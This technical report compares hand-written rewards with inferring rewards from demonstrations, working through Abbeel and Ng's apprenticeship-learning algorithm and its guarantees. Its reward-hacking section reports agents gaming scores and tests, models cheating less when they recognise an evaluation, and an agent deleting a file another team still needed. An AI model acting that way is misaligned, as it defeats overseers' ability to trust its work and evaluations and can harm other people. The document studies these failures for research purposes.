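# Apprenticeship learning as an alternative to hand-written rewards, and its failures in unseen states

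## What apprenticeship learning is and the problem it was meant to solve

Apprenticeship learning is a machine-learning method for teaching a task by demonstration. An expert does the task, an algorithm infers from the recording a numerical score that would explain the expert's choices, and a second algorithm trains a controller to maximize that score. Researchers developed the method around 2000 because reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a controller by trial and error, requires someone to write the score beforehand, and for many everyday tasks nobody knows how to do that. Highway driving was one of the first examples.

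### The highway as a decision process

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) tests the method in a small driving simulator. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The simulation runs at ten steps a second. Three of the controller's five actions steer the car smoothly into one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road to the left or right. Since the car cannot slow down, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

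The standard model for situations like this is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, each describing the situation at one instant (which lane the car is in, where the other cars are), and a set of actions. The dynamics give the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. On the highway, they cover both how the car responds to the wheel and what the other drivers do. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A starting distribution D gives the probability of starting in each state, and a reward function R gives each state a number, higher for better states.

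A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. Its value is the reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash ten seconds ahead weighs about 37 per cent as much as a crash now. Reinforcement learning is the family of algorithms that look for a high-value policy by acting, observing the reward and adjusting.

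The demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng recorded show how much behaviour depends on the reward. One of them drove the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The style they labelled "nice" puts avoiding collisions first and then prefers the right lane, while the "nasty" style hits as many cars as possible. The two styles have the same road, traffic and controls, and differ only in the reward.

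### Easy to show, hard to score

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with chores such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward in chess is obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that play against themselves to maximise this reward alone have overtaken the best human players. There is no such number for scrambling an egg. Reward specification is the problem of finding a reward function whose maximisation yields the desired behaviour.

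Driving is closer to the egg. Abbeel and Ng list some of what a driver cares about: a safe following distance, staying off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, not too many lane changes. Making the list is the easy part. A reward function also has to fix the rate at which each item trades against the others, typically as a set of weights w on measurable features φ of the state:

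R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Changing those weights can abruptly change behaviour. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 1 point and each tenth of a second off the road carries a penalty of 0.01. Ignoring discounting, a five-second detour off the road loses 0.5 points, so the best policy swerves around a slow car. If the off-road penalty rises to 0.03, the same detour loses 1.5 points, so the best policy drives into the car.

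People can drive well without knowing how to score driving numerically. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but "do not believe they can confidently specify a specific reward function" for it. A footnote adds that the goal may be easy to state in English, for instance as the driver's "personal happiness". The difficulty is writing happiness as a function of lanes, speeds and distances that an algorithm can compute.

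In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. The designer gives +1 for an action near the junction that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car it must follow, and −1 for an action that does the opposite. This reward accounts for the need to match the traffic's speed but ignores the gaps in front and behind, so a policy could collect every available point while merging a metre from another car's bumper.

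That would be a mild case of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a reward in a way its designers did not want. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), treats this danger as inherent in optimisation, because optimising a function can sacrifice anything the function leaves out.

A parent can teach a teenager to drive without specifying a reward function, by driving while the teenager watches. The parent makes all the necessary trade-offs while driving, and nobody has to name them. For example, a driver who passes a lorry at a certain distance has already weighed the risk against the time lost, and a recording of the drive contains the result.

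### Three ways to get a policy

One way to build a driving policy is to write a reward by hand and train the policy with reinforcement learning. This works well when the objective is clear, as in chess, and the policy can practice easily. Gammelli and colleagues recommend considering this approach before any kind of imitation if a good simulator is available.

A second option is to skip the reward and copy the expert. In behaviour cloning, the engineer records pairs of states and expert actions, then fits a model, such as a neural network, to predict the action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward, model of the dynamics or trial and error. That simplicity is a large part of its appeal. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone of the expert learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but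 it can fail at intersections the expert never visited. Small errors also tend to carry the clone into unfamiliar states like these, a problem known as compounding error.

The remaining option is to infer the reward from the demonstrations and then optimise it. The inference step is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In the city example, the inferred reward might put weight on high speed limits and few stop signs, which also exist on streets the expert never used. Most IRL algorithms repeatedly adjust the reward, find a good policy for it, and compare that policy with the expert. This takes a lot of computation because each pass requires solving a whole decision problem, normally with a model of the dynamics or a simulator. IRL also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's actions follow from the expert's reward. The simplest is that the expert acts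 optimally.

Papers define "apprenticeship learning" differently. Abbeel and Ng use it for all learning from an expert, as a synonym of imitation learning and learning from demonstration. This includes cloning, IRL and an older technique in which a robot arm is penalized for straying from a demonstrated path. They note that the older technique doesn't work for highway driving because the traffic is different every time. Rawat and Rust instead list the term among the names for supervised copying, which they distinguish from IRL. In this report, apprenticeship learning means only inferring a reward by IRL and then training a policy on it.

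### From Russell's question to Abbeel and Ng

In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment. According to a summary on the web forum LessWrong, Russell was interested in understanding humans and animals as well as training machines. They have no visible reward function, but IRL might reconstruct one from their behaviour.

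Ng and Russell published the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then gave three ways of choosing one from the set. Two assume that the whole policy is known, and the third needs only a finite number of recorded trajectories, which is the realistic case. In every version, a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour equally well, a problem they called degeneracy. Arora and Doshi point out that the set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since any behaviour is optimal under it. To choose among the rewards, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives.

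In 2004, Abbeel and Ng settled for finding a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, without guaranteeing that they could recover the reward itself. They proved that an algorithm can do this from a limited number of demonstrations when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

Economists had been working on nearly the same problem for longer. Rawat and Rust describe how econometrics and machine learning started independently and arrived at similar mathematics for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. The technique has since grown far beyond the two-minute driving demonstrations. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

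### Why learn the reward at all

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes more work than behavioral cloning. Abbeel and Ng justify the extra work by citing what they call the founding presupposition of reinforcement learning, that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

The highway simulator shows how a reward can be more succinct than a policy. It has fifteen features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Fifteen weights therefore define the task, whereas a policy has to specify an action for every arrangement of traffic.

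Transferability follows from how an optimal policy depends on the dynamics. In state s, the best action is the one that maximises

Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and V\*(s′) is the value of continuing optimally from s′. The dynamics P appear in this expression directly, and they enter again through V\*. If the road ices over, the best action may change in every state, although what the driver wants is exactly what it was. Someone who holds the reward can compute a new policy. Someone who holds only the old policy has no straightforward way to revise it. Russell made this argument early on, and Arora and Doshi repeat it with a smaller disturbance than ice: a change in the noise of the dynamics is likely to be enough to make a copied policy unusable.

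Econometrics uses the same reasoning. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the rate, so past data show little about the effects of a lower tax. The study estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict how people would behave under other rates. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how well the preferences were estimated and whether they stay the same when the tax changes.

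The same two conditions apply to a learned driving reward, and the second is more troublesome. Russell's argument is about the expert's actual reward, but apprenticeship learning only estimates that reward from the states the expert visited. Two candidate rewards can both explain everything in the recording and still imply different actions on an empty verge at night. Abbeel and Ng state that their performance guarantee comes from matching the expert's behaviour and does not require the true reward. Their theorem therefore does not prove the transferability that motivates the method.

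### Three meanings of "unseen"

Claims that a learned reward "generalises" are hard to compare because writers have different kinds of novelty in mind, and there are at least three kinds on the highway.

The car may meet an arrangement of traffic that is missing or almost missing from the expert's recording, even though the road and the car behave as they did for the expert. Two minutes of driving at ten steps a second gives 1,200 samples, which cover a tiny share of the possible arrangements. From here on, "unseen state" means a state of this kind.

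The learner may face a different distribution of starting states than the expert did. For example, the expert may always have started in the right lane on a clear road, while the learner has to take over in the left lane, boxed in. Each state the learner passes through might appear in the demonstrations, but far less often than the learner now meets it. This matters for guarantees such as Abbeel and Ng's, which bound a policy's average value over starting states drawn from a distribution D. A policy can do well on that average and badly from a start that is rare under D. Arora and Doshi use "generalizability" to cover both new starting states and unobserved states and actions, but a test for one can easily miss failures in the other.

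The dynamics may also change, for example when the road is wet or the vehicle is heavier than the expert's. In robotics, the dynamics often differ from the start because the expert is a person and the learner is a machine with a different body. Gammelli and colleagues note that a policy that is optimal for one may not be optimal for the other. The expert's action can then be wrong even if every state is familiar. The argument for learning a reward is strongest in this case, provided the learned reward is accurate and someone retrains the policy under the new dynamics.

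How much of the original problem apprenticeship learning solves depends on whether learning the reward avoids reward hacking and whether the resulting policy works in unseen states. Reinforcement learning optimises a learned reward just as hard as a hand-written one, and the expert's demonstrations give no direct evidence of what to do in unseen states.

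## Whether to write the reward by hand: the evidence on reward hacking

Whether apprenticeship learning is worth the extra effort depends on how often hand-written rewards go wrong and whether training from demonstrations avoids the same failure.

### The boat race

CoastRunners is a video game in which players race boats around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained to maximise those points, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way along the track and did not finish the course, but it scored 20 per cent more on average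 than human players.

Training longer would not have helped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a two-minute race passes 60 targets, while each five-second lap of the lagoon hits three. The circling boat would hit 72 targets in two minutes. Circling is then the better policy under the stated reward, so a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner.

Points for targets are a case of reward shaping, as Google DeepMind (2020) explains. The designer hands out some reward along the way because a reward that comes only at the finish is hard to learn from, and this can change which policy is optimal. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The designer picks a function Φ(s) that measures progress, and each step earns

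F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the reward for finishing. Over T steps the discounted total collapses to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A boat that circles gives back on one half of the lap what it gained on the other. The repair works only if somebody sees the danger in advance and has a good measure of progress. On a racecourse, distance along the track will do. It is much less clear what would do for scrambling an egg.

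OpenAI listed learning from demonstrations first among its suggested remedies, reasoning that nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the course, so an agent that imitates them would too. The argument is sensible for CoastRunners, but it assumes that the demonstrators want what the designer wants. An agent trained on recordings of players who circled the lagoon for points would learn to do the same.

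### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

The boat is an anecdote about a single agent. Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the problem experimentally in four environments: traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose management and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed "proxy" rewards, trained agents of varying capability on them, and used a separate true reward only to measure the results.

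Agents with larger neural networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward. Giving agents finer control over their actions left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, more testing for infection gave the agent better information and had a similar but slight effect. Some of the drops in true reward were sudden, and the agents' visible behaviour typically changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions.

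One of the traffic tasks shows how this can happen. Cars merge onto a highway, and the designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed, which seems equivalent. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 18 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, its journey never ends, but the other nine continue at 21 and the average is 18.9. Small networks learned to merge the car, while large ones learned to stop it on the ramp.

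A designer who had tested only the small networks would have seen nothing wrong with the reward. This is a problem for hand-tuning, because an adjustment may work only for the agent it was tested on. Pan and colleagues caution that network size is an imperfect measure of capability, and the results from present-day language models, discussed below, are much less consistent.

### How experts write rewards

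In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 reinforcement learning practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92 per cent said by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 experts a small task and watched them work.

The task is a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

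Even so, 53 per cent of the experts wrote a reward whose optimal policy was not the one they intended. The researchers trace many of these errors to experts scoring each situation by how good it seemed, whereas the algorithm adds rewards up over time.

A hand-written reward can rank states correctly and still lead to the wrong behavior. If food and water are five steps apart, a reward might give an agent 1 point for each step when it is not hungry, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both. An agent that does the task properly eats for about ten steps until it gets thirsty, walks five steps to the water at −1 each, and walks back at 0.8 each, for a total of 9 points in 20 steps. But the optimal policy never eats. It stands by the water and drinks whenever it is thirsty, which earns 0.8 on about 18 of the 20 steps and −1 on about two, for 12.4 points.

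Sixty-eight per cent of the experts also overfit their reward to one training set-up, meaning that it beat some alternative there but lost to it across set-ups in general. To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for the same world, changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm. They ranked the rewards by how well the resulting agents did the real task, and the rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated. This weakens the case for tuning rewards by hand instead of learning them. It also means that a comparison between a learned reward and a written one can depend on which algorithm the engineer tuned the written one for.

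Researchers in autonomous driving have made similar mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight sanity checks, applied them to published reward functions, and found flaws in nearly all of them. According to Booth and colleagues, all the publications in that survey reported designing their rewards by trial and error.

One of the checks concerns risk. It asks at what crash rate driving and staying parked earn the same average reward. Let a successful trip earn S, a crash cost C and a parked car get 0. If a fraction p of trips end in a crash, the average is (1 − p)S − pC, which is zero when

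p = S / (S + C)

If S = 10 and C = 100, the break-even crash probability p is 1/11, so the reward favors a car that crashes on one trip in twelve over a car that stays parked. This happens even though the reward ranks success above parking and parking above crashing, and the crash penalty is ten times the reward for success. For driving to be worthwhile only below one crash in 100,000 trips, C has to be about a million.

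Even a million-point penalty may not be enough if future rewards are discounted. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox treats discounting as a source of misalignment, alongside shaping and trial and error. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a million-point penalty for a crash one minute ahead counts for about 2,400 points now. This calculation takes five minutes and needs no simulator, so there is little excuse for skipping it. It can expose a bad weight, but not a consideration that the designer forgot to include.

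### Rewards made of tests and graders

Language models are the most widely used systems that companies train with reinforcement learning today, and their rewards are rarely weighted sums of features. The state is the text so far and any files the model can read. The action is the next piece of text or the next command. The reward comes from a program that tests the result, or from a person or another model that grades it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that most such measures are proxies. Passing unit tests stands in for working code, and user ratings for helpful conversation.

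A designer who writes a reward for highway driving has to decide how bad a crash is relative to a detour. Using a test suite as the reward avoids that decision, but an agent can often pass the tests without doing the work they are meant to check.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June 2026. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task disallows. The tests were meant to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, and 71 hours when they were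 discarded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. Cheating had made the score nearly useless as a guide to ability, and a training reward becomes a poor guide in the same way when an agent games it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string by attacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) used an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions and flag anything outside the rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. Asking the models afterwards helped little, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

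An obvious response to reward hacking is to tell the model not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks and three prompts of increasing severity, and audited all 1,518 resulting runs. Under the baseline prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating, so only 26.1 per cent of attempts were honest solutions. With the sternest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the propensity to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in four the warning backfired. Stating the goal in English therefore reduces cheating considerably, but too much remains for a task such as driving a car.

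Models differ widely in the newest reward-hacking figures. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with a reward-hacking benchmark covering 20 models. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The tasks are ordinary office and engineering work. In one, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table adds figures from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

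| Model | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

The top rows suggest that developers can train with imperfect rewards and still get agents that almost never cheat, but agents may cheat less when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version,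 Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This is a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, a low rate of reward hacking in that test may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) cites some supporting evidence from Anthropic's own audits of the related model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

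Rates also depend heavily on the test. On peralice's own benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheats about 30 per cent of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10 per cent. On Gray Swan's, both cheat 4.1 per cent of the time. None of these numbers is a safe estimate of how often a model games its reward in general.

It is also unclear whether stronger models are more prone to gaming, as Pan and colleagues' agents were. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training matter more. Rogero found the wider evidence mixed. Two of the studies in the overview show more cheating by more capable models, except for one developer's models in each study, and a third shows less. Developers also train their newer models differently, sometimes specifically against cheating, so comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of capability as Pan and colleagues' experiment did.

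### Models before and after reinforcement learning

This evidence shows that written and checkable rewards are easy to game, but it does not yet show that imitation is safer. A useful test is to compare closely related models, one trained mostly by copying examples and the other by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to reproduce example answers, is behaviour cloning.

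*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, that can be done honestly or by a shortcut. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 then received mainly supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap appeared in all four families of tasks.

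V3's lower rate of cheating probably has little to do with being too weak to get far enough to try, since it completed 77.8 per cent of the tasks and R1-Zero completed 81.2 per cent. Thaman acknowledges a more serious limit, which is that the two models differ in everything that happened after the initial training, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, come closer to a before-and-after test. They tested four pairs of open models in eight settings, from customer service to programming. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model's rate of gaming was higher in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged over models, the rate rose by 301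 per cent in the coding settings and by 43 per cent in the others. The training problems included a lot of code, so the models may have carried over what they learned there. The capability objection is stronger for this study, because some of the earlier models struggled to make any progress in the more complicated settings.

The two studies agree on the direction of the effect but differ greatly on its size. Thaman's pair differs by a factor of 23, whereas the other study compares DeepSeek V3 with a different successor, R1, and finds a rise of 56 per cent. Reinforcement learning does not always make a model cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training includes it, took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks.

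The pair with the smallest rise is the most interesting for imitation. Its starting model, from the OLMo family, had been trained to copy the written reasoning of two other models that were trained with reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues are not surprised that further training changed it less. A plausible explanation is that it had already picked up some of those two models' behavior.

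Experiments show that models can learn reward hacking by imitation. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm. Its rate of reward hacking then rose from 28 to 78 per cent on tasks where hacking required significant harm. The fine-tuning involved no reinforcement learning. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that seeing a single example can be enough to lead agents to cheat. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests counted as accepted, 33 per cent cheated without an example. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

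Supervised learning can also go wrong when the training examples contain no cheating. Rogero cites a study of models trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. The models learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals and the label was easier to predict from the hospital than from the lungs. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A driving policy that copies an expert could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by braking whenever the car ahead shows its brake lights and never learning to watch the distance.

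So the comparisons favour imitation if the demonstrations are clean, but the imitation method that did best was behaviour cloning. Apprenticeship learning, by contrast, includes a reinforcement learning stage, and *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a learned reward can fit its data closely and still produce a bad policy when an algorithm optimises it. None of these studies settles the choice, because none compares a reward inferred from demonstrations with a hand-written one on the same task.

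### Choosing between a written reward and demonstrations

It is worth trying to repair a written reward before giving up on it. Thaman did this by restricting which files agents could read, verifying intermediate steps and protecting the grading code. Shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of cases, and task success hardly changed (83.2 against 82.8 per cent). For a task with a definite right answer, this kind of repair takes far less work than collecting demonstrations and inferring a reward from them.

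The repair may not last. When Thaman made honest solutions harder to reach but left the shortcuts unchanged, all 13 models took more shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.2 per cent, and R1-Zero's from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. An engineer should therefore test a reward on tasks as hard as the real ones, with an agent as strong as the one that will eventually use it.

A hand-written reward is good enough when the agent can't tamper with the check on whether the job is done, and doing the job is the easiest way to pass that check. Chess qualifies, and so does writing a program that must give correct outputs on hidden inputs. If the reward has weights, they should also pass the crash-rate arithmetic. During training, the engineer should track a second measure of success that isn't used to train the agent. If the reward keeps rising while that measure falls, the agent is gaming the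 reward.

Demonstrations are a better source for the reward than writing it by hand when people do the task well but can't put numbers on what they are trading off, and when the result is hard to check except by watching how someone did it. Examples include choosing a following distance when driving and cleaning a table without breaking anything. But if the demonstrators were chasing a score or a bonus, their recordings contain whatever shortcuts they found, and someone has to screen those out before learning starts.

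In many tasks, some parts of the reward are easy to write by hand and others are easier to learn from demonstrations. On the highway, a collision is easy to detect, so the engineer can write that penalty by hand and use recordings for spacing, lane choice and comfort. Another option is to optimise a written reward while penalising the policy for straying far from some reference behaviour, which human demonstrations could supply. Laidlaw (2025) reports in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that such a penalty outperformed existing methods of limiting reward hacking in realistic settings. However, a policy held close to the reference has less room to improve on it.

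## How to infer a reward from demonstrations and train on it

Most later methods of inferring a reward and training on it keep the overall loop of Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm and change one of its parts.

### Turning recordings into feature expectations

The engineer first picks the features φ, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the highway they are simple indicators, such as 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. Every policy then has a list of feature expectations, the discounted sums of each feature that it accumulates on average:

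μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

For the right-lane feature, this is the discounted time the car spends in the right lane. If the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s), the weights come out of the average, and the value of the policy is

V(π) = w·μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value whatever the weights are, so an algorithm can compare a policy with the expert without knowing what the expert wants. The expert's feature expectations, μ_E, come from averaging over the recorded trajectories.

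### The loop

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with any policy π₀ and estimate μ(π₀), for instance by running the policy in a simulator.
2. Find the weights w, with length ‖w‖₂ at most 1, on which the expert outperforms every policy so far by the widest margin t. In symbols, t is the maximum over w of the smallest w·(μ_E − μ(πⱼ)).
3. If t is at most ε, a tolerance that the engineer sets, stop.
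4. Otherwise, train a new policy by reinforcement learning on the reward w·φ, estimate its feature expectations, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 does the inverse reinforcement learning. It uses the same calculation as a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap.

In an invented example, a road has a left lane, a right lane and a verge, and the only two features are the share of time in the right lane and the share on the verge. The expert spends 60 per cent of the time in the right lane, 10 per cent on the verge and the rest in the left lane, so μ_E = (0.6, 0.1). The starting policy never leaves the left lane, so μ = (0, 0). The first weights favour the right lane over the verge by six to one, and the best policy for them stays in the right lane all the time, at (1, 0), which is more than the expert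 did. The expert's widest margin over both policies is now 0.1, reached by putting all the weight on the verge. Training on this reward produces a car that drives only on the verge, at (0, 1). On the next pass, no weights make the expert outperform all three policies, so the margin is zero and the loop stops.

None of the three policies drives like the expert, but a mixture of them has exactly the expert's feature expectations. At the start of each trip, the car picks one policy at random and follows it to the end. It has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right lane, 30 per cent the left lane and 10 per cent the verge. The expert may have used the verge only to get past slow cars, whereas the mixture spends one trip in ten entirely on it, and these two features cannot represent that difference.

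In Abbeel and Ng's method, the engineer can finish either by computing the mixture of policies that comes closest to μ_E or by looking through the policies and picking one that behaves acceptably. With k features, the mixture needs at most k + 1 of the policies, so an engineer with fifteen features has at most sixteen to look through.

Gammelli and colleagues present a simplified version that returns only the best-matching policy and the last set of weights. In the example, that policy would keep the car in the right lane, and its feature expectations would be 0.41 away from the expert's. The last weights would all be zero, so they would be useless as a reward. An engineer who wants the guarantee in the next section should keep the whole collection.

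Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version of step 2, the projection method, which needs no optimisation software. It keeps a running point μ̄, which starts at μ(π₀). After each new policy, with feature expectations μ, it moves μ̄ along the line towards μ to the point nearest the expert:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + [ (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / (μ − μ̄)·(μ − μ̄) ] (μ − μ̄)

The new weights are w = μ_E − μ̄, and the margin t is the length of w. On the invented road, t falls from 0.1 to 0.051 and then to 0.033, so the projection method takes more passes there than the original method. In Abbeel and Ng's grid-world tests, the projection method converged slightly faster.

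### What the match guarantees

Suppose a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, and the true reward is w\*·φ for some unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Then

|w\*·μ(π) − w\*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w\*‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the length ‖w\*‖₂ is never more than the sum of absolute values, ‖w\*‖₁. The policy is therefore within ε of the expert under the true reward and every other reward of this form.

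The derivation doesn't use the weights from the loop, so it doesn't matter whether they resemble the true ones. The expert doesn't have to be optimal either, but if the expert drives badly, the policy will match the bad driving.

The guarantee applies to the mixture of policies. The unmixed collection has a weaker guarantee that, whatever the true reward is, at least one of its policies comes within ε of the expert. Which policy that is depends on the true reward, which nobody knows. A policy later trained from scratch on one of the weight vectors has no guarantee.

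The guarantee also requires the dynamics and the distribution of starting states to stay the same, because μ(π) and μ_E depend on both. On an icy road, the difference between μ(π) and μ_E can grow so large that the inequality gives no useful bound.

If the expert also cares about something the features leave out, the loss grows in proportion to how much that omission can matter in any one state. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation, but the constant of proportionality can be large. Discounted sums can magnify a per-step error by up to 1/(1 − γ), and the error can affect both the expert's total and the learner's. With γ = 0.99, an omission worth up to 0.05 per step can reduce the learner's total by up to 10 points out of a possible 100.

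### How many passes and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems about the cost of getting this guarantee. The first bounds the number of passes through the loop. For k features, the margin falls to ε after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

passes. The proof rests on a fact about step 4. The new policy is optimal for w, so it scores at least as well as the expert on w. The line from the current best mixture to the new policy must then pass closer to the expert, and the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time. With k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the proof's own constants give about 6,900 passes. The experiments used about 30, so the theorem is more useful as proof that the loop ends than as an estimate of when.

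The second theorem covers the number of demonstrations, m. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value is no more than ε below the expert's if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

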